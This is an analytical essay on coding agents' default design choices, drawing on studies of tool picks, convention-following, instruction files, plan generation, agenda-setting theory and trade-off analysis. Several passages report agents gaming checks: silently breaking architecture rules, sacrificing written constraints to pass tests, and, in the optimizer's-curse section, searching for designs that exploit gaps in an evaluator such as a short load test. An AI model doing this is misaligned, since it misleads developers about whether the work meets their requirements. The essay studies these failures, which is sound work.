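Amplifying, a research group that writes partly for companies selling developer tools, has measured agents' defaults more systematically. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (February 2026), Ong and Vikati sent Claude Code requests that named no product, covering 20 categories of tool across four small new projects. Three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) each answered 270 prompts three times, for a total of 2,430 responses. Other Claude Code agents then read the responses and identified a main recommendation in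 2,073 of them.

Claude Code's most common choice was to write its own solution instead of recommending a product, which it did in 252 responses (12%). It did so frequently in 12 of the 20 categories, but custom code was the top pick in only three: feature flags, which switch parts of a program on for some users (69%), authentication (48%) and real-time updates (21%). GitHub Actions came second overall with 152 picks, but it was an option in only one category, while custom code was an option in all of them. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom picks by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine. At that rate, the 252 would fall to roughly 200.

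In other categories one product dominated. GitHub Actions received 94% of the picks for automated building and testing, and Stripe received 91% for payments. For databases, 58% of the picks went to PostgreSQL, a relational database, and none to MongoDB, although Claude Code often mentioned MongoDB as an alternative. For deploying the Python project, 82% went to the hosting company Railway, and the traditional large cloud providers were not the first pick in any project. An agent with these defaults might well give the notification service a relational database and a host that nobody at the shop had considered.

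In some prompts, users asked for a choice ("i need a database, what should i use"), either to delegate the decision or to get advice. In others, they asked only for a feature ("add user authentication"), which invited the agent to make a decision implicitly. The count doesn't separate these two kinds of prompt. Claude Code also didn't always make an identifiable pick, and in 136 of the responses without one, it asked a clarifying question.

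Ong and Vikati warn that their counts can't show whether the models favor a tool because it is good or because it was common in the training data. The three models had the same top tool in 18 of the 20 categories when compared within one programming ecosystem, but all three come from one company.

*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, March 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. Each agent gave 735 responses to the same prompts, which covered 12 categories and five projects. A program extracted the agents' picks, and a manual review then corrected 224 of the 1,470 picks. The two agents had the same top pick in 7 of the 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code.

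Agreement on custom code is weaker than agreement on a product. Two agents may both write their own rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can make, but build entirely different ones. Ong also counted any response in which the agent wrote working code as custom, whatever products it mentioned, which inflates the category. The 7 of 12 figure is therefore weak evidence of how similar the resulting systems would be.

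When asked about ways to run JavaScript, Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of responses, and Codex picked it in 13%. These figures come from 30 responses per agent. For feature flags, Codex picked Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of responses. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% but never picked it. Ong points out that training data or documentation could produce the same pattern without deliberate steering. The cause may matter less to a team than the effect, since choosing an agent can also mean choosing some of its developer's products. This supports Konrad and colleagues' claim that choosing a model is an architectural decision.

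Agents agree much more on small matters of code. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested four agents on six choices in which both options passed the same tests, such as whether to return a record's ID as a number or as text. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol. With no relevant code to imitate, they chose the more direct option in 359 of 360 runs. Not all of these choices are design decisions. A chain of if-statements is easy to replace later, but changing IDs from numbers to text can break other programs that expect numbers.

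The default design for a whole system can be equally plain. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, an August 2026 study from Siemens, Canedo had Sonnet 4.6 build a task-management service three times from functional requirements alone. All three versions offered every required operation and had a flat structure in which the parts shared one data store. Canedo's own design instead gave each part its own data and used an event bus to pass messages between them.

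Without guidance, the agent in Canedo's study chose a simple architecture by default, although Canedo concludes that such an agent invents none. An AI judge gave the unguided versions an average of 5.08 points out of 10, against 8.42 for versions built from a prose description of the intended architecture. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the judge marked the programs on how well they matched a design that the unguided agent had never seen. But the unguided versions also scored lower on code quality, at 7.33 against 9.00. A team of four might still prefer a flat structure for a small service that keeps everything in memory.

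### Existing code as a source of defaults

Most agents work on existing software, where earlier code can override their own preferences. Agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs when every existing operation used the option they did not prefer. This result isn't surprising, because Zhu and colleagues had told them to follow the project's conventions, an instruction many projects give.

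Their test program had three files for handling tasks and three for handling projects, and the agents had to add another operation for tasks. When one task file used a given option and the other five files used its rival, the new code adopted that option in 21% of runs. The rate rose to 49% with two task files and 96% with three. When only the three project files used the option, the rate was 4%. In the Sonnet 4.6 trials that the researchers checked to see whether the agent had overlooked the project files, the files were in view every time, and about half of the transcripts discussed the conflict.

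The position of a naming style within the task files also mattered. When the style appeared once, in the file that lists tasks, Sonnet 4.6 used it in the new code in 11 of 15 runs. When it appeared in both of the other task files instead, the model did not use it in any run. Opus 4.8 showed no detectable effect of position in a similar test, so the effect may differ between models.

These were small coding patterns in a small program, and agents may choose databases or queues differently. But in four open-source projects, the agents again followed nearby code, in all 945 classifiable cases of error handling and in 85% of cases for the format of replies. A developer who tells an agent to "follow our conventions" is therefore also letting it decide which files represent the convention. The agent can end up copying a hurried workaround next to the new code instead of following the practice in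 the rest of the company.

### Whether a written rule binds the agent

Writing the choice down works very well in the simplest case. Zhu and colleagues set all the existing code against a target option and then varied the guidance, using Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-6-sol on two of the six choices:

| Guidance | Runs that passed the tests and used the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example only | 38 of 60 |
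| A written rule that takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The rule worked 60 out of 60 times in the task description and 60 out of 60 times in the agent's instruction file. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. When given only an example, the agent had to weigh it against the existing code, and Sonnet 4.6 ignored the example in all 15 runs on ID format.

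Each run tested one rule about one small change, and the rule explicitly overrode what the agent would find in the code. Teams' own rules are often less clear. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, November 2026) compared the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. The files were accurate about where things are, and an estimated 2.2% of their references to files and folders were real errors. Their rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts were less reliable. Of 184 such rules, 33 were already broken when they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken.

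A broken rule often describes an architecture that the team wants but does not yet have. An agent then finds one design in its instruction file and another in the code. If the rule includes a reason, as in "Do not import this library; we are replacing it", the agent can tell that the code is out of date. Otherwise, it has to guess which of the two is out of date. In a census that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of the directives in such files gave no reason. In their own data, 0.29% of commits with traces of an agent broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other commits, but 14 breaks in total are too few to show whether agents break rules more often than people do.

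The number of rules matters too. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), from August, covers 15 models and 36 general instructions, none of them about software design. On average, the chance that a model obeyed any particular instruction, when given *k* at once, was close to

0.72 × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

This gives 72% for a single instruction and 38% for nine, which is the number the notification service would have with its four limits and five lines that fix its design. The factor of 0.922 is an average across models, which ranged from 0.72 for the worst to 0.98 for the best. With twelve instructions, a model at 0.98 would still follow each one about 80% as often as it follows an instruction given alone. A coding agent can also check and repair its work, so these figures don't predict how often it would break a design rule.

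*ANCHOR* (October 2026), a benchmark of constraints in coding tasks, distinguishes several reasons an agent can fail to satisfy a written constraint. The agent may not notice the constraint, may misread it, or may lack the skill to satisfy it. It may also understand the constraint but sacrifice it for another goal, such as passing the tests. In that case the agent has made its own trade-off, and a developer who sees only the passing tests will not know about it.

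Better formatting helps weaker models more than stronger ones. Canedo described one architecture in five formats, from ordinary prose to diagrams and code, and gave each to six models three times. Average scores differed across formats by only 0.17 points out of 10 for Sonnet 4.6 and by 0.92 for GPT-5. For the other four models (Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), they differed by 0.83 to 2.42. Gemini 2.5 Flash built a third of the required operations from prose and all of them from TypeScript definitions.

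No format removed every implicit decision. In Canedo's design, a new comment on a task had to trigger a notification to the person responsible for the task. The component that handled comments had no information about who that was, and the rules barred it from querying the component that did. Sonnet 4.6 had to work around this in every format. In some runs, another component passed the information along, and in some prose-based runs, the agent silently broke the rule. The architect's six strict rules left this design question to the agent, probably without the architect noticing.

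Obeying the rules can also make the program work less well. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service for articles and comments repeatedly, with more and more requirements about its internal structure. The lowest level specified only the web framework, and the highest added a layered architecture, a database and a library for accessing it. They tested the behaviour of every version with the same 291 checks. The eight combinations of model and agent software that passed more than half of the checks at the lowest level averaged 78% there and 49% at the highest. The models in these combinations were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5.

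That is a drop of 30 percentage points. Ghimire and Damian cite it as 27, but Dente and colleagues reported 30 both in May 2026 and in their version for an October conference.

The agents mostly did what the rules required. Dente and colleagues scored a program as zero if it broke a structural rule, but leaving out this penalty changed no combination's result by more than 2.7 points. The programs had the prescribed structure but returned wrong data or crashed. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by 19 points on average and requiring the layered architecture lowered them by 9, while requiring the library made almost no difference. But the easiest tasks did not require a database, so the database rule added work as well as removing a choice. Some of the drop would probably have occurred even if the agents had picked a database themselves.

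More detail sometimes helped. GPT-5.2 passed 27% of the checks when it was told which architecture and database to use, and 48% when it was also told which library to use, but each figure comes from only 12 runs. The models in this study are older than gpt-6-sol, which Zhu and colleagues tested, and newer agents will probably lose less.

The five extra lines in the shop's specification would probably get the team the design it wrote down, but that design might not work as well as the agent's default. If the team compares the two only by the number of tests passed, the default has an advantage unrelated to what four people can maintain.

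## Generated plans: how a list of options steers the choice

A developer who wants a say in the agent's choices can ask for a plan before the agent builds anything. A generated plan is a proposed design and the steps to build it. It reveals decisions that the agent would otherwise make by default, but only the ones the agent writes down.

Such a plan can be very detailed. Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025), in *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from early 2025, a written description of attribute-driven design, a method in which an architect works through the most important requirements in several rounds. The model planned the rounds and then built up one long architecture document. It contained diagrams of the system's programs and data stores, diagrams of how the parts cooperate on each task, the interfaces between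 them, and a table of design decisions. For each decision, the table listed the requirement behind it, the reason for it and the discarded alternative. Readers can see from the table that there was a choice, but every alternative is presented as already rejected.

An agent can also submit several plans and let the architect pick one. If it chose three of the notification service's 48 designs at random, the architect's favourite would be among them one time in 16, and the best of the three would rank about twelfth on average. With five plans, the best would rank about eighth.

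An agent's list may be better than a random one because the agent leaves out weak designs, but its plans may also differ very little. If all three plans use the same host, a relational database, a queue and a single program, and differ only in the programming language, the architect decides just one of the five design questions because the agent has already decided the other four.

### One plan, take it or leave it

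Political economists have studied how much power comes from writing the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget for residents to vote on. If they reject it, they get a fallback budget set by law. Only the official can propose a budget, and the official wants the largest one that will pass.

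The same reasoning applies to designs. On a scale of how elaborate a notification service is, 0 means there is no service and 10 means every channel has its own program, queue and database. The architect's ideal is 4, and designs get worse for the architect the further they are from 4. The proposer's ideal is 10.

If the architect can only accept or reject a single plan, rejecting it means having no service, which is 4 points from the ideal. The architect will therefore accept any plan up to 8, which is also 4 points away. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes.) A proposer who knows this proposes 8, so the architect makes the final decision but ends up no better off than with no service.

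The proposer gains more when the fallback is worse. If a rough version at 2 is already running, the architect will accept nothing above 6. Surprisingly, Romer and Rosenthal point out, a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without their approval, because rejecting a proposal then no longer leaves the budget at zero. An architect who sees the first plan on the day before a deadline has a poor fallback and can be persuaded to accept more.

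A coding agent may not want anything in the way that a superintendent wants a budget, but a bias in its proposals can still leave the architect far from 4. Suppose the agent learned from the public code of large companies, and its plans cluster around 7. The architect accepts 7 because it is better than no service, and the team maintains a more elaborate system than it wanted. Romer and Rosenthal's official may also sincerely believe that the community needs the money.

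A biased proposer will arrive at exactly 8 components only if it knows the architect's limit or follows a procedure that finds it, such as repeated revision. An agent that starts at 10 and removes one component after each rejection will get to 8 on its third plan, and an architect who compares each plan only with having no service will accept it. To get 4, the architect would have to reject that plan and read four more.

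The architect also has to be able to tell an 8 from a 10. Lupia (1992) describes conditions under which any uncertainty leaves voters to choose between the status quo and the proposer's favourite. In this example, that choice would be between 0 and 10, without even the compromise at 8.

### Second proposals and amendments

A second proposal helps the architect even if it loses. If another agent proposes 3, the architect can get within 1 point of the ideal without the first agent, so the first agent's plan must be no higher than 5 to compete. The right to amend works the same way, and its value depends on how much effort an amendment takes:

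| What the architect can do instead of accepting | Points lost by doing so | Most elaborate plan the architect accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Have no service | 4 | 8 |
| Keep a rough version at 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Take a second proposal at 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Change the plan to 4, for effort worth 1 point | 1 | 5 |
| Change the plan to 4, for no effort | 0 | 4 |

A written plan can be easy to change. In the study by Cervantes and colleagues, the model proposed adding a service mesh, a layer of software that manages traffic between programs. When the researchers questioned the added complexity, the model revised the design to use a more capable version of an existing component instead. But to raise that objection, the researchers had to know how much work a service mesh takes to run.

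The second proposal has to come from a source with a different bias. Little changes if the architect asks the same agent again and gets 7.5 instead of the first plan's 8.

Asking for more than one option helps even when the proposer may hide some. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2022) study a principal who sees only the projects that a subordinate chooses to reveal. They measure regret, the difference between the value of the best available project and the value the principal gets. Allowing several proposals lowers the worst possible regret, and two are enough for the full benefit. One is the subordinate's favourite and the other is the principal's favourite among those available. The principal must sometimes pick the subordinate's favourite so that the subordinate has a reason to reveal the other project. The principal must also be free to reject both, because otherwise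 the subordinate would submit only its own favourite.

A coding agent probably has less reason than a department head to hide options. The team could ask it for the plan it recommends and the plan four people could most easily maintain, and keep the right to refuse both.

Proposers sometimes offer a choice for their own benefit. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020), the proposer doesn't know what the other side will veto. Under some conditions, its best strategy is to offer everything between the status quo and its own ideal, which would let the architect choose 4. The menu narrows when the two sides are more likely to agree, because the proposer then worries less about a veto. If the proposer knew the other side's preferences exactly, it would make a single offer at 8, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. An agent that has learned from an architect's past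 approvals is closer to knowing those preferences than a new agent is, although it would exploit that knowledge only if something in its training rewarded that.

Teams that vote on plans have an additional problem. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four options and three voters, who could be three developers comparing designs:

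| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Developer 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Developer 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The team starts with Z. Someone proposes Y, and developers 2 and 3 vote for it. X then beats Y with the votes of developers 1 and 2, and W beats X with the votes of 1 and 3. The team ends up with W, although all three developers prefer Z to W. Ali and colleagues prove that the proposer gets W even when voters foresee the outcome and can vote differently, if there are at least three rounds, the last round is known, and the proposer can adapt each proposal to the previous vote. They cite earlier work in which an unlimited number of rounds severely reduces the proposer's power.

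An agent can't lead a lone architect with a consistent ranking in a circle, since the architect accepts only plans they rank above the current one. To lead a team in a circle, the agent would have to make its proposals in the right order, which is unlikely by accident. But a team that votes on a series of revisions should still compare the last one with the first.

### Deciding in advance which plans are acceptable

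The architect can also act before the agent proposes anything. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) analyse a principal who announces which projects are permitted and lets an agent with different preferences choose among them. The principal can check the chosen project but doesn't know what else the agent could have done.

In the working-paper version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) show that the principal should forbid some projects that are better than nothing whenever the agent may have several to choose from. Suppose the agent has found a plan worth 30 points to the architect and another worth 80, and prefers the first. With a minimum of 0, the agent picks the first plan and the architect gets 30 points. A minimum of 50 rules out that plan, so the architect gets 80. But if the agent finds only the first plan, the stricter rule leaves the architect with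 nothing.

The best minimum therefore depends on how much the agent searches. Suppose each plan is worth from 0 to 100 points to the architect, with all values equally likely, and the agent chooses among acceptable plans for reasons unrelated to what the architect wants. With *n* plans and a minimum of *m* (as a fraction of 100), the architect's average is 100 × (1 − *m*ⁿ)(1 + *m*)/2 points. The first bracket is the chance that at least one plan qualifies, and the rest is the average value of a plan that does.

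| Plans the agent finds | Average without a minimum | Best minimum | Average with it | Average if the architect picked from all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 59 | 74 | 83 |
| 20 | 50 | 83 | 89 | 95 |

In this example, a more thorough agent doesn't help the architect unless there is a minimum. Even then, it helps a lot only if the architect raises the minimum from 59 to 83. Similarly, Armstrong and Vickers prove that in their own model, under certain regularity conditions, the permitted share of projects should shrink when the agent has more of them.

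In this example the agent is indifferent to the architect's wishes. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) studied how much worse the result can be when the agent's preferences oppose those of the principal (here, the architect). They proved that with a suitable minimum, the principal always gets, on average, at least half the value of picking the best of the same plans directly.

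To prove this, ignoring ties, we set the minimum *m* at the median value of the best plan, so that at least one plan qualifies exactly half the time. *S* is the sum, over all the plans, of the average amount by which each exceeds *m* (counting zero when it falls short). The best plan is worth at most *m* + *S* on average. Under the rule, the architect gets at least *m* whenever any plan qualifies, which contributes *m*/2. For any plan, all the others fall short at least half the time. If that plan qualifies then, the agent has to propose it, whatever its own preferences, and the architect also gets its excess over *m*. Summed over all the plans, this contributes at least *S*/2, for a total of at least (*m* + *S*)/2.

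With five plans from the example above, *m* is 87. Half the time the architect gets nothing, and otherwise at least 87 points, so the average is at least 43.5, which is more than half of 83 (about 42). If the values to the two sides are independent, as in the table, the guarantee improves from 50% to about 63%.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The agent draws a known number of plans independently from the same distribution.
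- No plan has a negative value for the architect, and rejecting everything is worth zero.
- The architect knows the distribution well enough to set the minimum, can measure the value of the plan that arrives, and sticks to the rule.

The last step of the proof relies on independence, because it requires that when one plan is good, the others are no more likely to qualify. The guarantee is also relative to the best plan the agent found. If the agent never considers a key-value store, the architect is guaranteed only half the value of the best design without one.

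A specification works like the permitted set because it defines in advance which designs are acceptable to the team. The notification service's specification permits 48. People usually set the limits in a specification to exclude designs they couldn't accept, but Armstrong and Vickers' result suggests making them stricter. If the team could pay €400 a month but expects a thorough agent to find good designs for €200, it can set the limit at €200 and relax it if nothing qualifies.

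This works for cost because the team can check a bill, but someone first has to turn "easy for four people to maintain" into a measurable limit, such as a maximum number of separately running programs. Dente and colleagues found that stricter limits on structure can make the finished software less reliable.

### How good and how varied the plans are

Cervantes and colleagues had two professional architects assess the model's plan for a system that sells event tickets. Each architect judged the plan against eight requirements. In their 16 verdicts, they said the plan satisfied the requirement five times, partially satisfied it nine times, and did not satisfy it twice. Both negative verdicts concerned recovery from failures. The plan used a component of the payment service to move traffic to a backup region, which the system as a whole should handle. The document did not mention this component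 anywhere else.

The researchers deliberately made few corrections, to see what the model would produce by itself. The architects came from one company and had 90 minutes, and much stronger models have appeared since. The document still impressed the architects, which is a reason for caution as well as praise, because a plan that looks thorough can contain a component that makes no sense.

Newer systems divide the work among several agents. *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with analyst, modeler, designer and evaluator agents. It can look up architectural standards and earlier designs. On ten cases, it produced more complete and modular architectures than MetaGPT, a more general multi-agent system. Architects in industry also gave favourable feedback on its designs for ten real specifications. The underlying model made a large difference.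 GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 did better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama3.3 on most measures.

Completeness and modularity are properties of a single design, so they don't show whether a second design from the same system would be a real alternative. Some evidence suggests it might not be. Cervantes and colleagues also had their model design a hotel pricing system three times without the method, using a different prompt or template each time. All three designs divided the system into small services that exchange messages. The first two also mistakenly sent prices to outside systems that were supposed to fetch the prices themselves.

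Three designs from one model are a small sample, and the model may have made a sensible choice, since the published design for the real hotel system also used small services. The repeated mistake is more worrying, because an architect who compared the first two plans would have seen them agree on it and might have taken that as confirmation. Zhu and colleagues found that small coding choices can be even more uniform.

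Three plans from one agent may therefore be worth little more to the architect than one. In the earlier calculation, the best of three random designs ranked about 12th of 48 on average, while a single random design would rank between 24th and 25th. If the second and third plans are near-copies of the first, the architect reads three documents, but the best of them can still be expected to rank close to 24th. The guarantee of one half doesn't cover near-copies either, because they are not independent draws.

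Some tools get variety by having people list the options. Cervantes and colleagues describe ARLO, which uses a language model to find the requirements that affect the architecture, then matches them to a table of architectural choices and computes the best combination. The user can adapt the table. Because ARLO can't select an option that isn't in the table, whoever maintains it has the proposer's power to limit the choice.

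An agent's plan can also influence the architect's own ideas. Designers who have seen an example tend to reproduce its features, including its faults, which psychologists call design fixation. An architect who has read a plan with a queue may think only about which queue to use, which makes the right to amend the plan less useful. Architects can avoid this by sketching a design before they open the agent's plan. The sketch also gives them a second proposal, which limits the influence of the agent's.

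### Plans that exploit the evaluator's errors

One remedy for a short list is to generate thousands of plans and keep the one with the highest rating. But ratings contain errors, and picking the highest rating favours plans that were rated too high, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the architect's ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the top-rated plan will be overrated by about 8 points if there are three plans, 22 if there are 48, and 32 if there are 1,000.

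Some researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, think the problem gets much worse when an agent is trying to get a high rating, because its search favors plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. For example, an agent searching for the notification service with the best result in a ten-minute load test may find a design that keeps every message in memory. This design is very fast but loses all the messages when the machine restarts. A longer test would catch it, but the agent would then search for a design that exploits another gap in the test.

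On this view, a smarter evaluator would not solve the problem. Checking a plan may not be easier than writing one, as people often assume, when the writer knows how the checker works and optimises against it. The proposed alternative is an agent that cares about the result itself rather than the rating. Such an agent would reject the in-memory design because it loses messages, whether or not a test could detect the loss.

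Critics reply that this moves the problem to training. Developers still have to instil the right goal, and an agent that has learned a slightly wrong one will search just as hard for plans that serve it. They also argue that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the agent can't find its remaining errors. Defenders answer that imperfect training is a risk for both kinds of agent, but an agent that pursues ratings also works against its own evaluator.

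Both sides are mainly concerned with agents that search enormous numbers of plans and are far more capable than their evaluators. An architect who compares three plans faces a much weaker version of the problem, and even under the original argument, choosing among a few options in everyday life does little harm. But the critics point out that a short list isn't necessarily safe, since something selected the plans on it. In the system by Li and colleagues, the evaluator repeatedly assesses the other agents' work and the design improves in response. A few rounds of this are mild optimisation and probably useful. But after many rounds, a favourable report from that evaluator would be weaker evidence than the same report from an evaluator that had played no part in the design.

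A fixed minimum reduces the pressure, because the agent can stop at the first acceptable plan, but it doesn't remove the errors. If a check wrongly passes 1% of bad designs, an agent that submits 100 different bad designs has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An architect who sees only the design that passed can't tell how many failed before it, so the plan should include the number of attempts along with the result.

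## Trade-off surfaces: what they settle and what they cannot

An agent can give the architect a comparison of every design it has considered, instead of a few finished plans. The comparison can rule out some designs regardless of the architect's preferences. If one design costs less than another and is no worse in any other respect, the team has no reason to choose the more expensive one.

Let *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₘ be the criteria, each measured so that lower is better. Design *x* dominates design *y* if *f*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *f*ᵢ(*y*) for every criterion and *f*ᵢ(*x*) < *f*ᵢ(*y*) for at least one. The trade-off surface, also called the Pareto front, is the set of designs that no other available design dominates. Moving from one of these designs to another improves one criterion and worsens another.

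### Six candidates for the notification service

The table compares six of the 48 permitted designs, all written in Python. The figures are invented. Recovery time is how long notifications take to resume after a failure.

| Design | Cost per month | Delay | Recovery time | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosting firm, relational database, direct call, one program | €120 | 2 s | 40 min | – |
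| 2. Hosting firm, relational database, queue, one program | €150 | 5 s | 15 min | – |
| 3. Cloud provider, key-value store, queue, one program | €210 | 4 s | 6 min | – |
| 4. Cloud provider, key-value store, queue, separate programs | €340 | 3 s | 4 min | – |
| 5. Cloud provider, relational database, queue, one program | €230 | 6 s | 10 min | 3 |
| 6. Hosting firm, relational database, direct call, separate programs | €180 | 2 s | 45 min | 1 |

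Design 5 is worse than design 3 on all three criteria. Design 6 is as fast as design 1 but costs more and takes longer to recover. The team can drop both, which leaves four designs on the surface.

Experienced people miss improvements of this kind. *A linear programming approach to inverse planning in Gamma Knife radiosurgery* compares computed treatment plans with manual plans for the Gamma Knife, a machine that treats the brain with focused radiation. In almost 60% of cases, the computer found a plan that dominated the manual one. Discarding dominated designs takes no judgement about priorities, so it is a good job for an agent.

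Choosing among designs 1 to 4 does take such a judgement. Suppose customers don't notice a few seconds of delay, so only cost and recovery time matter. Going from design 1 to design 2 costs €30 more a month and saves 25 minutes of recovery, or €1.20 per minute. Going from 2 to 3 costs €60 for 9 minutes, and going from 3 to 4 costs €130 for 2 minutes. The right design then depends on a single number:

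| Monthly value to the team of recovering one minute faster | Best design |
|---|---|
| Less than €1.20 | 1 |
| €1.20 to €6.67 | 2 |
| €6.67 to €65 | 3 |
| More than €65 | 4 |

This is progress, because the team only has to place its number within a range. But it can't get that number from the comparison. The number depends partly on facts, such as how often the service fails, and partly on how much the team minds a complaint or a 3 a.m. phone call.

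A trade-off surface also rules out fewer designs as the number of criteria grows. If the designs' rankings on different criteria were unrelated, on average about 4 or 5 of 48 designs would be undominated with two criteria, 11 with three, 19 with four and 34 with six. Criteria that conflict, as cost and recovery time often do, leave even more designs undominated.

### A criterion nobody listed

The three criteria in the table leave out what the team can maintain. Suppose the four developers work with relational databases every day, but none has ever run a key-value store. They estimate that design 3 would take 20 hours of maintenance a month and design 5 only 8. Design 3 then no longer dominates design 5, and neither does any other design, since designs 1, 2 and 6 take longer to recover and design 4 costs more. Design 5, which the agent discarded, is back on the surface and may well be the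 one the team wants.

Adding a criterion can bring back eliminated designs, but it can't eliminate any more unless two designs tied on every earlier criterion. A rival that dominates a design on the longer list must be at least as good on every criterion of the shorter one, so it either already dominated the design there or tied with it on all of those criteria. A short list may therefore eliminate a good design, and a longer one leaves more of the choice to be made by other means.

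The Gamma Knife paper makes the same exception, advising planners never to accept a plan off the surface unless something outside the computer's cost function matters. The paper's cost function captured two common measures of plan quality only indirectly, so its method could not guarantee an undominated plan on those measures.

How well an AI model can use a technology is a new criterion for software teams, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual selection methods overlook it. They had six models write code with competing Python libraries and found differences of up to 84% in quality scores between libraries with similar functions. In one example, GPT-4o's code for a mapping task scored 49 out of 100 with the library Shapely and 90 with its rival GDAL. Newer models probably make fewer basic errors, but the library that scored best often differed between models. A team that counts this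 criterion may therefore have to redraw its trade-off surface when it changes agents.

Whoever lists the criteria can remove a design before the architect sees it. An agent can make this easier to notice by reporting each discarded design with the one that dominated it. A developer who reads "design 5, dropped in favour of design 3" may remember that design 3 uses a key-value store and nobody on the team knows those.

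### The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method

Architects had a procedure for finding missing criteria long before AI agents. Kazman, Klein and Clements developed the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *ATAM* (2000). The method brings together a system's stakeholders, including users, maintainers, testers and managers, to examine a proposed architecture.

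The method has nine steps. An evaluator explains the method, the project manager presents the business goals, and the architect presents the architecture. The architect then names the main approaches in the design. The group turns vague goals such as "reliable" into concrete scenarios, arranges them by quality in a "utility tree", and ranks them. For the notification service, a scenario might be "The queue stops at night, and messages flow again within 15 minutes." The evaluators analyse how the architecture handles the most important scenarios. Next, all the stakeholders propose more scenarios and vote on them, and the evaluators repeat the analysis for the scenarios that get the most votes. Finally, they present the results.

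The analysis looks for sensitivity points, tradeoff points and risks. A sensitivity point is a parameter that strongly affects some measurable quality. In the notification service, the batch size (the number of messages the program takes from the queue at once) could be a sensitivity point because it affects the delay. If larger batches also lower the cost, the batch size is a tradeoff point, a parameter that affects two qualities differently. A risk is an important decision that nobody has made yet, or one whose consequences the team doesn't fully understand.

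Kazman and colleagues considered it impossible to predict exact figures early in a design, so they did not try. They also gave no formula for choosing a design. Participants express their preferences by voting, and a developer who will be on call can raise maintenance as a concern before anyone has compared designs without considering it.

The method's drawback is its cost. A full evaluation takes three to four person-weeks, and Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, estimate that it costs $5,000 to $10,000. They had four AI agents play the customer, the manager, the architect and the evaluation team, and tested this setup on 18 published evaluations that used the method and 21 that used its predecessor. The agents took two to five minutes to complete an evaluation with the full method, at a cost of about $0.40 at most.

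Two of the researchers rated the agents' reports. With the full method, average scores out of 5 ranged from 4.1 to 4.5 for relevance and from 3.2 to 3.6 for completeness, depending on the model. The agents listed more risks than the human teams had, but they mixed trivial risks with critical ones and often ranked small problems, such as mismatched software versions, above structural ones. In one case, an agent raised an important scenario that the human evaluators had missed.

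The saving is smaller than it looks. The agents started from tidy summaries of published cases, whereas in a real evaluation someone has to get this information from incomplete documents and people who disagree. The "customer" was also a model answering from the documents, so no real customer or maintainer stated a preference or cast a vote. Kakran and colleagues leave the final recommendations to a human architect because agents lack information about the company's budget and the team's abilities. A team could write both into the prompt, and Kakran and colleagues suggest giving agents more of this context, but someone still has to think to include it.

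An earlier study had a similar result with a simpler tool. Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, gave Microsoft's Copilot the coursework of seven groups of students who had applied the method. Copilot found more trade-offs than every group and more risks than most. Its choice of scenarios clearly differed from the students' in only 4 of 30 cases. But some of the extra trade-offs involved cost and usability, which the students had been told to ignore, and the study did not assess how serious the extra risks were. Both studies suggest that agents are good at adding to the list of concerns, but deciding which concerns matter is still harder.

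### The best-looking design disappoints

Before anyone has built the system, the figures used to compare designs by dominance are estimates, and even small errors in them can change the result. If the estimated recovery times of designs 3 and 5 each have an error with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, there is about a 17% chance that design 5 recovers faster, in which case design 3 doesn't dominate it.

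The errors also bring back the optimizer's curse, which makes the top-rated option look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the size of this effect for equally good options whose estimates are correct on average and have independent errors. The top-rated of three options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the top-rated of ten by 1.54.

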